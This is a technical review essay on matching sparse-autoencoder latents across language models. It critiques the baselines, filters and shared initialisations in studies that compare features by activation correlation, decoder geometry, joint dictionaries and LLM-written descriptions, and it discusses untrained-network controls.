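A shared start may also explain a puzzling result from Borobia and colleagues, who compared SAEs trained before and after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. At low levels of pruning, 50 to 80 per cent of latents matched, but SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds matched on fewer than 4 per cent. The paper treats the second figure as a floor and concludes that the comparison reflects real effects of pruning. But that figure is a ceiling, because two SAEs trained on different models should not agree about 20 times as often as two trained on the same model.

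The comparisons across pruning levels all used seed 0. If that seed gave the SAEs the same starting weights, many latents could match because training had not moved them far from those weights. This would also fit the paper's main finding, that rarely active latents survive pruning best. In one case, 76 per cent of the least active fifth of latents matched, compared with 15 per cent of the most active fifth. Training adjusts a latent mainly when it is active, so rarely active latents would tend to stay closest to their starting weights.

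If every SAE had the same initialization, the match rate could still be a fair way to rank pruning methods, but it would not be the share of features that survived pruning. Matching the seed 0 SAE from the original model with the seed 1 SAE from the pruned model would show how much of the agreement depends on the shared initialization. Comparing each trained latent with its initial direction would show how far it had moved.

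## Matching sparse-autoencoder latents between models

Two SAEs trained on the same model can be compared by their decoder directions. This usually fails between models, because each training run gives the residual stream its own arbitrary axes, so the same feature can point in unrelated directions. The directions can also differ in dimension, as in Gemma-2-2B (2,304) and Gemma-2-9B (3,584). Most studies therefore match latents by when they are active, and several report high similarity. The strength of this evidence for universality depends on which latents the studies kept and what they compared the scores with.

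### Pairing by activation and scoring by geometry

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did not expect SAEs on different models to learn identical latents. They expected the latents to have a similar arrangement. If the latents for three words form a triangle in one model, their counterparts should form a similar triangle in the other, perhaps rotated. They tested this in four steps:

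1. Run the same text through both models and record every latent's activation on every token.
2. Pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlate most strongly with its own.
3. Discard the pairs that fail a set of filters.
4. Compare the arrangement of the remaining decoder directions in the two models.

The filters removed a pair if any of a latent's five strongest activations fell on punctuation, a space, a line break or a padding token. They also removed pairs whose latents shared none of their five strongest tokens, pairs with a correlation below 0.1, and, in the main results, pairs in which several latents shared a partner.

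Lan and colleagues then scored how similarly the two sets of latents were arranged, using two methods. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main directions of variation in each set, finds weighted combinations of them that correlate across the pairs, and averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two latents in one model and between their partners in the other, then correlates the ranks of those distances. Rotating one set changes neither score. SVCCA is less strict because it can give some directions more weight than others, whereas a high RSA score requires the distances themselves to rank similarly.

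### High scores for a minority of latents

The SVCCA score between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.009 for ten random pairings of the same latents. The RSA score was lower, at 0.195, compared with about 0.0004 for random pairings. The filters kept roughly 10 to 30 per cent of pairs in the main experiments, typically 20 per cent.

| Models compared | Pairs kept | SVCCA | Random pairings |
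|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | About 10–30% | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | About 50% | 0.84 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 0.30 | Not given |

The filters can change the score greatly. In one comparison of Pythia layers, removing pairs with shared partners raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. For two SAEs trained on the same small model, removing the latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing the latents for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the increase did not come just from having fewer pairs.

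Lan and colleagues give a sensible reason for excluding latents that are active on punctuation. Two matched latents may both be active on an exclamation mark, even though one is responding to a name earlier in the sentence and the other to a word about food. But the excluded latents are still part of the SAE, so the score describes only the latents that remain.

The score of 0.70 therefore applies only to the selected pairs and does not mean that 70 per cent of latents have counterparts. The share of pairs kept is not a match rate either, because filtering would discard a punctuation latent even if it had a perfect counterpart. If an SAE has 16,384 latents and 20 per cent survive, the study has tested the arrangement of about 3,300 of them. Even if every surviving pair were genuine, the study would not show how many of the other 13,100 have counterparts. Lan and colleagues likewise expect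 high similarity only in some subspaces, not across whole SAEs, and note that many parts of the SAEs did not match.

### Why the null should repeat the selection

The random pairings shuffle partners among latents that have already passed the filters. Scoring higher than they do shows that the pairing carries information, but even a crude pairing could score higher. Suppose the latents fall into groups for numbers, names and computer code, and the latents in each group point in similar directions. Pairing every latent with the wrong member of the right group would score far better than pairing at random.

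A test on groups of related words partly answers this objection. Lan and colleagues selected pairs of latents whose top tokens belonged to a category, such as time or emotions, and compared their SVCCA score with the score after shuffling the pairings within that category. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, the 228 time pairs scored 0.59, compared with 0.05 after shuffling, and the 24 emotion pairs scored 0.83, compared with 0.15. The shuffled score is higher for emotions because SVCCA finds accidental alignments more easily when there are few pairs. Between two Gemma models, the 21 country pairs scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, but the difference was not significant.

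The agreement is therefore at a finer level than broad topics. But the filters had kept only pairs that shared a top token, so shuffling the emotion pairs mostly separated latents for the same word. Scoring above that shuffled baseline may show only that both SAEs have latents for "pain" and "smile" and place them in similar positions.

A stricter null would repeat the whole procedure, for the same reason that every shuffle should repeat the search over layers. The researcher would shuffle the order of the text for one model, search for the best partners again, apply the same filters and score the surviving pairs. The correlations would be accidental, but some pairs would still pass the filters because they shared a word. Their score would measure how much agreement the filters create on their own. Lan and colleagues propose a related test, which compares each category with equally large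 sets of other correlated latents, but leave it for future work.

Repeating the search would also reveal accidental pairs. The Gemma comparisons used only 22,500 tokens, and many latents are active on very few of them. If two latents are each active once, on the same token, their correlation is exactly 1. If a latent and all 16,384 candidates were each active on one random token, at least one candidate would match the latent perfectly about half the time. Such pairs would probably lower the geometric score, but they make the number of surviving pairs harder to interpret. A check on Pythia with 90,000 tokens gave similar scores apart from one outlying layer, which suggests that the small sample did not cause the main pattern.

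### A randomised model and retrained SAEs

Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with SAEs trained on a copy whose weights were random except for the trained embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Both similarity scores were very low, and only about 1 per cent of pairs remained after filtering. They concluded that their method detects structure in the trained model and not just patterns in the text.

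The fair comparison for that 1 per cent is the 2 to 4 per cent of pairs that survived when both models were trained and the researchers used their own SAEs, not the usual 20 per cent. They trained these SAEs on 100 million tokens, whereas the public Pythia SAEs in the main experiments were trained on about 8 billion. The control also compares an untrained network with a trained one, so it would not detect agreement between two networks with different random weights, which might arise because they process the same text.

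In a second control, the researchers trained two SAEs on Pythia-70m with different seeds. Their SVCCA score at the same layer averaged 0.376, whereas an SAE compared with itself scores about 1. On a one-layer model trained on children's stories, SAEs with two different seeds scored 0.94 after filtering. Because these ceilings come from other SAEs and differ so widely, they don't establish how close the Gemma score of 0.70 is to the highest possible value.

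The Gemma Scope SAEs all started from the same seed, but this probably does not explain the 0.70, because the two models' directions have different numbers of dimensions. The shared seed could matter more in the comparison of Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version, where the SAEs have the same shape.

### Transformers and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, avoided the filtering problem by averaging over all latents. They compared the transformer Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a running state that it updates at each token. The two models share a tokenizer and a training dataset.

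The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer of both models. They compared each Pythia latent with every latent in all 24 Mamba layers across 1 million tokens and kept the highest correlation. They ran the same search on a second Pythia model with a different seed and on a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia model. For a null baseline, they replaced the Mamba SAEs with random ones that had the same number of latents and the same sparsity.

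| Pythia-160M latents compared with | Average best-match correlation |
|---|---|
| Random SAEs | Below 0.196 in an estimated 99% of repetitions |
| Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
| Pythia-160M trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Retrained SAEs on the same Pythia-160M | 0.806 |

Comparing the Mamba result with the two ceilings shows that retraining the SAEs accounts for more of the shortfall from a perfect 1 than the difference between a transformer and Mamba does. Retraining lowers the average to 0.806, changing the model's seed lowers it by a further 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.044. For more than 60 per cent of Pythia latents, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the other Pythia model.

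The order of these averages stayed the same with TopK SAEs (0.643, 0.680 and 0.726) and in models with 2.8 billion parameters (0.792, 0.847 and 0.878). But an average of best matches depends on the direction of the search. Searching Pythia for matches to Mamba's latents gave 0.74, while the reverse search gave 0.68. For Pythia and RWKV, a hybrid of transformer and recurrent network, the two directions gave 0.61 and 0.49. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the Pythia and Mamba searches to Mamba's larger share of simple latents, which tend to match well.

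More than a quarter of Pythia latents had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba latent. Most pairs with correlations near 1 were very simple, such as latents for a single word, prefix, digit or punctuation mark. Latents that GPT-4o rated as simpler also tended to match better. Latents for more abstract themes often had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because two latents for the same theme can respond most strongly to different examples. Two models can therefore share a feature even when the correlation between their latents is low.

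Punctuation latents were among the best matches for Wang and colleagues, but Lan and colleagues' scores went up when they removed them. The two studies measured different things. Two latents may be active on the same commas even though their decoder directions relate differently to the rest of their respective SAEs.

A more important limit of the random-SAE baseline is that it replaces the SAE's learned directions but leaves the trained Mamba model in place, so it does not show whether Mamba had to learn anything for the latents to match. A latent for one particular token could come directly from the input. The simplest latents have the highest correlations, and an untrained-network control matters most for them.

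Searching all layers also affects the average. A feature can persist in the residual stream through many layers, so SAEs at several depths may each learn a latent for it. Each of those latents counts separately in the average and has several chances to be matched. The 0.681 is an average over the latents in 12 SAEs, which probably represent fewer distinct features.

### Dictionaries trained on several models at once

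Researchers can avoid matching by training one dictionary on several models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE that takes activations from any one of several vision models and reconstructs those of the others. Crosscoders, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, take the activations of several models together as input. Each crosscoder latent has a single activation but a separate decoder direction for each model.

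These methods give every latent a possible counterpart from the beginning, and their objective can favour latents that serve several models. Suppose model A has a signal *x* and model B has a signal *y*, both with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is *ρ*. If the dictionary has room for only one latent, it could represent *x* alone and explain half the total variance. A latent that follows the sum of *x* and *y* would explain

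(1 + *ρ*)/2

of the total variance. With a correlation of 0.3, that is 65 per cent, so training would favour the shared latent. Yet *x* accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in *y*. The shared latent would correlate with each signal at about 0.81 and have a sizeable decoder direction in both models, so it would look like a strong match.

Limiting the number of latents, or how many can be active at once, encourages the dictionary to combine *x* and *y* into one shared latent. With looser limits, it could learn a separate latent for each. The number of shared latents therefore partly reflects the dictionary's size and training objective. A researcher could check a shared latent by looking for it in SAEs trained on each model separately.

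*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* reports shared latents for colours, textures, parts and whole objects. If an encoder that reads only model A can reconstruct model B's activations on new images, A must contain some of the same information as B. Such reconstruction is weaker evidence that each model has a distinct component for every shared latent, because joint training set the directions for both models.

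Joint dictionaries can also make models look more different than they are. Wang and colleagues warn that a crosscoder may split one abstract concept into two apparently model-specific latents if the models respond most strongly to different examples of it. The measured proportion of shared latents can therefore be too high or too low.

### Latents chosen by the same brain signal

Selecting latents by a common external signal can also make models look alike. In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on each of three models that process video, sound and text. From each model, they selected the 184 to 190 latents that best aligned with brain scans of people watching the sitcom *Friends*. For each pair of models, they then matched the selected latents one to one, using their activations at 13,383 points in the episodes.

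The average correlations, ignoring sign, were 0.526, 0.534 and 0.507. For a null baseline, the researchers shifted one set of activations in time against the other by every possible amount. The real correlations were more than 13 times as high as the largest shifted one. But shifting breaks every connection through the episode, including the connection to the brain signal that the researchers used to choose the latents, so this baseline cannot show how much of the correlation comes from that choice.

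If two latents each have a correlation of *c* with the same signal and have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is *c*². For the shared signal alone to produce a correlation of 0.52, each latent would need a correlation of about 0.72 with it. That seems high, because predictions from the full hidden states of seven such models had average correlations of only 0.34 to 0.38 with the responses of individual brain areas. If each latent had a correlation of 0.36 with the signal, their correlation with each other would be only 0.13.

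However, brain scans are noisy. If only a quarter of the variance in a recording came from the brain's response to the episode, a latent with a correlation of 0.36 with the recording would have a correlation of 0.72 with the underlying response. Two such latents would then correlate at 0.52 even if they shared nothing else. These numbers are only an illustration, but depending on how noisy the scans are, the choice of latents could explain much of the result or rather little of it.

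A useful control would be to choose the same number of latents from each model, with similar overall activity, but without using the brain data. If those latents matched equally well, the common episode would be enough to explain the agreement, whereas a weaker match would mean that selecting by the brain signal had raised the score. The reported correlations cover fewer than 200 latents per model and do not give a match rate for the rest.

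### A rotation between training runs

If two models have the same features on different axes, a rotation should let an SAE from one model work on the other. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested this on nine seeds of Pythia-70m and on a toy transformer that tracks nested brackets and has about 104,000 parameters. For each pair of seeds, McCann ran the same inputs through both models and found the rotation that best aligned their activations.

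He measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. A negative value means the reconstruction is worse than predicting the average.

| Result across seeds | Toy model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance before rotation | Negative in all internal layers | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
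| Explained variance for matched random noise | 0.94 to 0.98 | Not reported |
| Correlation of each latent's activations before rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of each latent's activations after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Average best decoder cosine | 0.89 | 0.91 to 0.93 |

McCann, who had fixed thresholds for several other tests in advance, concluded that SAEs are universal up to a rotation. The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the SAE reconstructs the noise in the table almost as well as the rotated activations. The noise consists of random vectors with the same mean and covariances as the toy model's activations, but none of the model's individual features. So a rotation could score well by aligning the directions in which the two layers vary most, even if few latents kept their meaning.

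The activation correlations test the latents more directly. McCann applied the same SAE to one seed's activations and to the rotated activations of another, then checked whether each latent was active on the same tokens. McCann did not search for a best match, so the number of candidates could not inflate the result. On Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, so it clearly recovers something the models share. But correlations of that size account for only 6 to 19 per cent of the variation, and the share of latents with correlations above 0.5 ranged from 15 to 51 per cent.

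McCann also argued that the rotations are random, with every rotation equally likely. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, compared with 32.00 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. Their rotation angles were also spread as evenly as expected. However, a rotation can pass both tests without being random. For example, moving the value of each of 512 neurons to the next neuron, and the last to the first, gives a distance of exactly 32 and perfectly even angles. McCann ruled out such reorderings separately, but other structured rotations could also pass both tests.

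The decoder cosines are harder to reconcile with random rotations. If one seed's axes were randomly rotated relative to another's, the same feature would point in unrelated directions in the two models. An SAE eight times as wide as the 512-dimensional Pythia layer has 4,096 latents. For that many random directions, the chance formula gives a best cosine of about 0.18, whereas McCann found cosines of 0.91 to 0.93. He attributes the failed transfer to encoders that read from rotated axes while the decoders match. But a decoder must reconstruct activations on the model's own axes, so its directions should rotate too.

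The high cosines could be explained by the SAEs sharing an initialization. If the two copies of a decoder direction each moved about 16 degrees from the same initial direction, independently of each other, the cosine between them would still be about 0.92. McCann trained and evaluated the SAEs on activations from only 65,536 Pythia tokens, so their decoders may not have moved far. The SAEs could still reconstruct activations well in that case, because an encoder can learn to combine a large set of nearly random directions.

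McCann does not say in the paper or in his summary, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), how he initialised the SAEs or which seeds he used for them, so this explanation remains a conjecture. Retraining the SAEs from different starting weights would test it. If the models' axes are randomly rotated and the high cosines came from shared starting weights, the cosines should fall to about 0.18.

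## Matching by written descriptions

Activations are hard to compare token by token when two models split text into different tokens, and decoder directions can't be compared when the models have different axes. Written descriptions avoid both problems. If a language model describes every latent in two SAEs, a researcher can look for descriptions that agree. However, a description such as "punctuation" can fit thousands of latents, so two latents with matching descriptions can have little else in common.

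### How a language model describes a latent

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, set out the usual procedure. Besides the model under study, it needs an explainer model to write descriptions and an evaluator model to test them:

1. Run a large body of text through the model under study and record where the latent is active.
2. Show the explainer some of the passages that activate the latent, and ask what they have in common. Two common versions use the five or 20 passages with the strongest activations.
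3. Give the evaluator the description and a mixture of passages, and ask which ones activate the latent.
4. Score the description by how often the evaluator is right.

The detection score is the share of correct answers when half the passages activate the latent, so guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and Belrose tested each description on 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that don't. For two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, the average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62.

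To match latents between models, the researcher compares their descriptions herself or asks a language model whether they mean the same thing.

The scores partly depend on which models write and test the descriptions. Delisle and Tan had a Qwen model and a Mistral model take turns in the two roles. For the 100 GPT-2 latents with the largest ablation effects, the average score was 0.47 when Qwen wrote the descriptions and 0.67 when Mistral did, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5.

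### What matching descriptions can hide

One latent might be active on commas in lists and make "and" more likely as the next word, while another might be active on full stops in legal citations and make a page number more likely. "Punctuation" would describe both, even though they would have different effects and never be active on the same token.

Descriptions based on the strongest activations also leave out the weak ones. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), a study of language models built from many specialised subnetworks, gives the explainer the five strongest contexts from 1.5 billion tokens. A latent active on one token in 10,000 would be active about 150,000 times in that text. If it responded most strongly to semicolons in computer code and more weakly to semicolons elsewhere, the explainer would get only the examples from code. *SAGE* (2025) warns that descriptions written in a single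 pass, without further testing, can fail to capture latents that respond to several patterns. Paulo and Belrose reduced the problem by showing the explainer 40 examples from the whole range of activations.

The explainer's instructions can also create agreement. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, the prompt includes the latent's depth in the network and a note that early layers tend to respond to specific tokens and middle layers to abstract properties. This may improve individual descriptions, but it would bias a comparison between models because latents at similar depths would tend to get similar descriptions.

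A description can score highly without being specific. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that is active only on pets. "Animal" fits every image that activates it, so a test using only those images gives "animal" a perfect score. They checked 18 scoring methods by doubling the number of inputs that each correct description covered. Balanced accuracy, which is equivalent to the detection score, fell noticeably in only about 54 per cent of cases.

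The detection score misses such errors when the latent is rare. Suppose a latent is active in 0.1 per cent of passages, and its description covers those passages and an equal number of others. The description is right about every active passage and roughly 99.9 per cent of the inactive ones, so its expected detection score is 0.9995 out of 1. The F1 score also depends on the share of covered passages that activate the latent, so it would fall from 1 to 0.67. The F1 score was one of five methods that passed both this test and a similar one for descriptions that are too narrow.

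Another test is to write new text that fits the description and see whether it activates the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this with a latent that Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their descriptions, had labelled as web development instructions. None of the new text activated it, because the latent responds more narrowly to code in the Dart programming language. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their own method's advantage, so it does not show how common such errors are. Such tests also favour descriptions that are too narrow, which is one reason *FADE* (2025) recommends combining several measures.

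Delisle and Tan measured how well descriptions separate a latent from similar ones. They chose 100 latents at random in each of eight models and had Qwen describe them. When the inactive passages were random, the models' average scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.83. When the inactive passages were ones that activated another latent with a similar decoder direction, the averages fell to between 0.64 and 0.71. On average, the descriptions lost about 40 per cent of their advantage over guessing. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) suggests that this happens because nothing in an SAE's training limits how similar its latents can be, so each may be interpretable without being clearly distinct from the others. A description that can't separate a latent from its neighbours in the same SAE can't identify the latent's counterpart in another model.

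### How often descriptions agree by chance

If descriptions fall into categories with frequencies *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₘ*, the chance that two random latents share a category is

*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *pₘ*².

Suppose 30 per cent of latents respond to particular words, 20 per cent to punctuation, 20 per cent to names, 20 per cent to topics and 10 per cent to code. The chance that two latents drawn at random fall in the same category is the sum of the squared shares, 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 22 per cent.

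Searching many candidates raises the chance of a match. For a latent in a category with frequency *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* random candidates is in the same category is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a punctuation latent, this is 89 per cent with 10 candidates and 99 per cent with 20. More specific descriptions help, but an SAE offers thousands of candidates:

| Number of equally common descriptions | Chance that two random latents agree | Chance that at least one of 16,384 candidates agrees |
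|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 81% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 15% |

The chance of an accidental match would fall below 5 per cent only if the explainer used about 320,000 equally common descriptions, or roughly 20 for every latent in the SAE.

Real categories can be much more uneven than these. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), a language model sorted 5,252 automatic descriptions into four categories: concepts, notation, particular words or scripts, and generic descriptions. A second model agreed on 92 per cent of them, and the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80. Since

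kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

the chance agreement must have been about 60 per cent. Two descriptions drawn at random from this set would therefore land in the same category about 60 per cent of the time.

The study used latents to match texts, such as formal mathematical statements. Without weighting, every task relied on the same few latents, and giving rare latents more weight improved the results in all 78 runs. Matches between descriptions could be weighted in the same way, so that sharing a common description such as "punctuation" counts for much less than sharing a rare one.

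### Well-described latents with no counterpart

Paulo and Belrose give three examples of latents with good descriptions whose assigned partners, in an SAE trained on the same model from another seed, were poor matches. Detection scores are in parentheses:

| Cosine similarity | Latent in the first SAE | Partner in the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.865) | Characters inside longer words, often not in English (0.56) |
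| 0.27 | Definite articles and other words common in legal language (0.91) | Punctuation or short words between clauses (0.46) |
| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions, usually in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |

By contrast, a pair with a cosine of 0.75 had almost the same description, for percentage symbols, and both descriptions scored at least 0.95.

Paulo and Belrose chose the unmatched examples for having a high score in the first SAE and a low one in the second, so they are not typical. Most latents with low similarity had low or average scores, and latents that recurred in more SAEs tended to have better descriptions. The examples show that an SAE can miss a property that another SAE represents clearly, but not how often this happens.

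They also show how matching by description could go wrong. Two latents in the first SAE respond to abbreviations in legal citations, so a judge might accept a single citation latent in the second SAE as a match for both. Two of the partners were described as punctuation, so a researcher who compared only the wording might count them as the same feature, even though both descriptions scored slightly below 0.5, no better than guessing.

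### A language model as judge

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, used descriptions to evaluate matches they had found by another method. They matched latents between layers of the same model rather than between models. They represented each latent by the model's internal states on the 500 tokens that activated it most, with stronger activations weighted more. The distance between two latents was their optimal transport cost, which is the lowest total cost of moving one weighted set of states onto the other.

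For each pair of layers, the researchers sampled 100 latents and found a match for each. A language model described the two latents in each pair separately, then judged whether the descriptions were similar, possibly similar or different. In a separate test, the researchers replaced latents with their matches and measured the studied model's loss, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next token.

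| Layers | Matching method | Judged similar | Loss after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | Optimal transport | 68.2% | 3.775 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | Decoder cosine | 66.2% | 3.774 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | Optimal transport | 58.6% | 2.7478 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | Decoder cosine | 20.4% | 2.7477 |

In Gemma, the judge accepted almost three times as many matches from optimal transport as from decoder cosine, but the loss was practically the same. Replacing so few latents may have little effect whether or not the matches are good, and the comparison doesn't include random replacements, which would settle this.

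The two tests disagreed more clearly between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2. One method, which chose matches by estimating how much one latent contributes to another, raised the loss to 3.955. Two methods that linked latents through the intermediate layers each gave a loss of 3.808. Yet the judge accepted 10.6 per cent of the first method's matches, compared with 6.8 and 7.8 per cent for the other two. The differences in acceptance rates are small for a sample of 100 latents, but the rates did not indicate that the first method's replacements did the most damage.

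The judge may also be biased towards optimal transport, because both rely on the strongest activations. If two latents are most active in similar contexts but differ in their weaker activations, optimal transport will tend to pair them and the judge will tend to accept the pair.

Cao and colleagues did not report how often the judge accepts random pairs. The lowest acceptance rate for any method was 4.4 per cent, and the judge would presumably accept random pairs no more often than that. A rate that low would be adequate for checking one proposed match, but too high for searching through many candidates. Even at 1 per cent, a search through 10,000 candidates would turn up about 100 false matches.

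Written descriptions can leave out details about when a latent is active. A latent described as "arithmetic", for example, might be active only when the first number is 5. In a test on simple addition, Cao and colleagues ran Gemma-2-2B on all 100 sums of two single-digit numbers and recorded which latents were active on the equals sign. Ten volunteers compared the matches without knowing which method had produced them, and rated optimal transport well above the other methods, including one in which a language model chose matches from written descriptions.

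### What descriptions do well

Descriptions remain useful where activations are hard to pair. If one tokenizer treats "Vancouver" as a single token and another splits it into three, the two models produce activation lists of different lengths. Averaging over words or passages could fix this, but it would blur latents that respond to one part of a word. Researchers could also use descriptions to compare models trained in different languages, which may have no suitable text in common.

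Descriptions may also work better than correlations for matching abstract features. Latents for the same theme could have matching descriptions despite the moderate correlations that Wang and colleagues found.

Descriptions can be hard to match because an explainer may word the same property in different ways. Boggust and colleagues addressed this with a structured language that has separate symbols for an exact string, variants of a word and a category of meaning. In one case, it replaced a long sentence about years, times and numbers with a symbol for the string "54". Its descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones and had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods. A common format makes matching descriptions easier to recognise, but different latents can still receive the same description.

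Some failed matches may reflect the explainer more than the models. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) points out that the approach assumes every interpretable latent has a meaning that fits into a few words. Descriptions are therefore safest as a first filter that reduces thousands of candidates to a few the researcher can test in other ways.

### Checks for a match by description

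Removing vague descriptions before matching should reduce accidental matches. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to filter out labels such as "things" and "terms", along with descriptions that give only the topic of a sentence. The removed latents still belong in the denominator of the match rate.

The judge should also rate shuffled pairs of descriptions. If it accepts 60 per cent of the proposed pairs and 40 per cent of the shuffled ones, common descriptions could account for most of the agreement. If the researcher chose the best match from thousands of descriptions, her null baseline needs to include a search too. One option is to search the latent's own SAE for other latents with the same description. If there are 30, finding one more in another model is only weak evidence that the model has learned a counterpart to that particular latent.

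A stronger test is to use the description of a latent in model A to predict when its proposed counterpart in model B is active. The test should use new text that includes weak activations and near misses, such as passages that activate similar latents. Predictions from the counterpart's own description show how accurate the predictions could be, and predictions from descriptions of similar latents in A provide a null baseline. Suppose the description of A's latent predicts the counterpart's activations with a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.50 for the counterpart's own description. The match is specific if descriptions of similar latents reach only 0.10, but if they reach 0.40, the description identifies only the right family of latents. The researcher should repeat the test on untrained networks, because their latents can also have descriptions with good scores.

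## Untrained networks and shared inputs as sources of agreement

Two networks can agree without having learned anything, because both receive the same text. If each has a latent that is active whenever the word "papers" appears, the two latents will match in their activations and descriptions, even if they reflect only the token's identity. Comparing untrained networks shows how much agreement can arise this way. Trained networks also share their inputs, so comparing them requires separating agreement that comes from learning from agreement that comes from the shared text.

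### How random layers preserve the input

Suppose an untrained layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W* with *m* rows. The weights are independent random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1/*m*. For any two input vectors *x* and *y*,

average of (*Wx*)·(*Wy*) = *x*·*y*.

A suitably scaled random weight matrix with 4,096 rows approximately preserves the dot products between its inputs, with a typical error of about 0.02 for input vectors of length 1. A second network with different random weights preserves the same dot products, so the two networks have nearly the same similarities between inputs and a CKA close to 1. Nonlinear steps distort these similarities but need not erase them. In a transformer, each layer also adds its output to the residual stream, so the token's original vector remains part of the sum.

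An untrained transformer gives each token in its vocabulary a random vector, or embedding, and reuses it every time the token appears. Two occurrences of the same token therefore start with a cosine similarity of 1, while two different tokens start with a similarity near 0. Every untrained transformer has this pattern, although the vectors themselves are unrelated across networks. Matching features by activation or description could find this shared pattern, but matching by decoder direction would miss it.

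### Sparse autoencoders on randomised language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same with four altered versions of the models:

- Starting weights: the model before its first training step.
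- Random weights and embeddings: random noise in place of every weight matrix, with the same average and variance as the trained matrix.
- Random weights, trained embeddings: the same, except that the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions keep their trained values.
- Noise embeddings: the trained model, but with a new random vector each time a token appears.

The last version is a negative control. Its layers are fully trained, but nothing links a vector to its token, so written descriptions should fail.

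A language model described 100 random latents from each SAE. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and judged, from the description, whether the latent was active on those tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the trained model and the three randomised versions largely overlapped, while the noise version stayed near chance. A test of only whether a passage activated the latent gave similar results. Scores for trained and randomised models differed more in smaller models, such as Pythia-70m.

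Too little SAE training did not cause the overlap, since a subset of the experiments with 1 billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results. Description scores also depended little on SAE quality. On Pythia-1b, SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time were clearly worse at reconstruction, yet their descriptions scored about as well as those of much larger SAEs. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not establish that the latents reflect learned computation, though they do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

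They did not match latents between networks, but their result shows a risk in matching latents by description. Two randomised models could each have a well-described latent for "papers", and a judge would correctly say that the descriptions agree.

Other scores separate trained models from random ones more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in the raw dimensions of three language models, without an SAE, and repeated the search on one randomly initialised copy of each:

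| Model | Trained | Random | Random model's share of the advantage over chance (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 36% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 52% |

The paper attributes what remains in the random models to similarities between input embeddings that pass through the random layers. A researcher who compared the trained scores only with 0.5 would have credited the whole advantage to training.

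### Why random networks can look sparse

SAEs work best when each activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of many. Heap and colleagues use a toy model to show how a random network could preserve this structure. Suppose an input is *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are directions and most of the coefficients in *z* are zero. A random layer turns it into

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

Only the directions have changed, so if two random layers receive the same inputs, SAEs that recover the coefficients *z* from each would have latents with perfectly correlated activations but unrelated decoder directions.

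A random network might also create sparsity. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated inputs from 512 artificial features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared them with unstructured noise of the same average and spread. SAEs could describe the structured inputs much more sparsely than the noise. After both passed through a random two-layer network, the difference was small, and SAEs could describe even the noise fairly sparsely.

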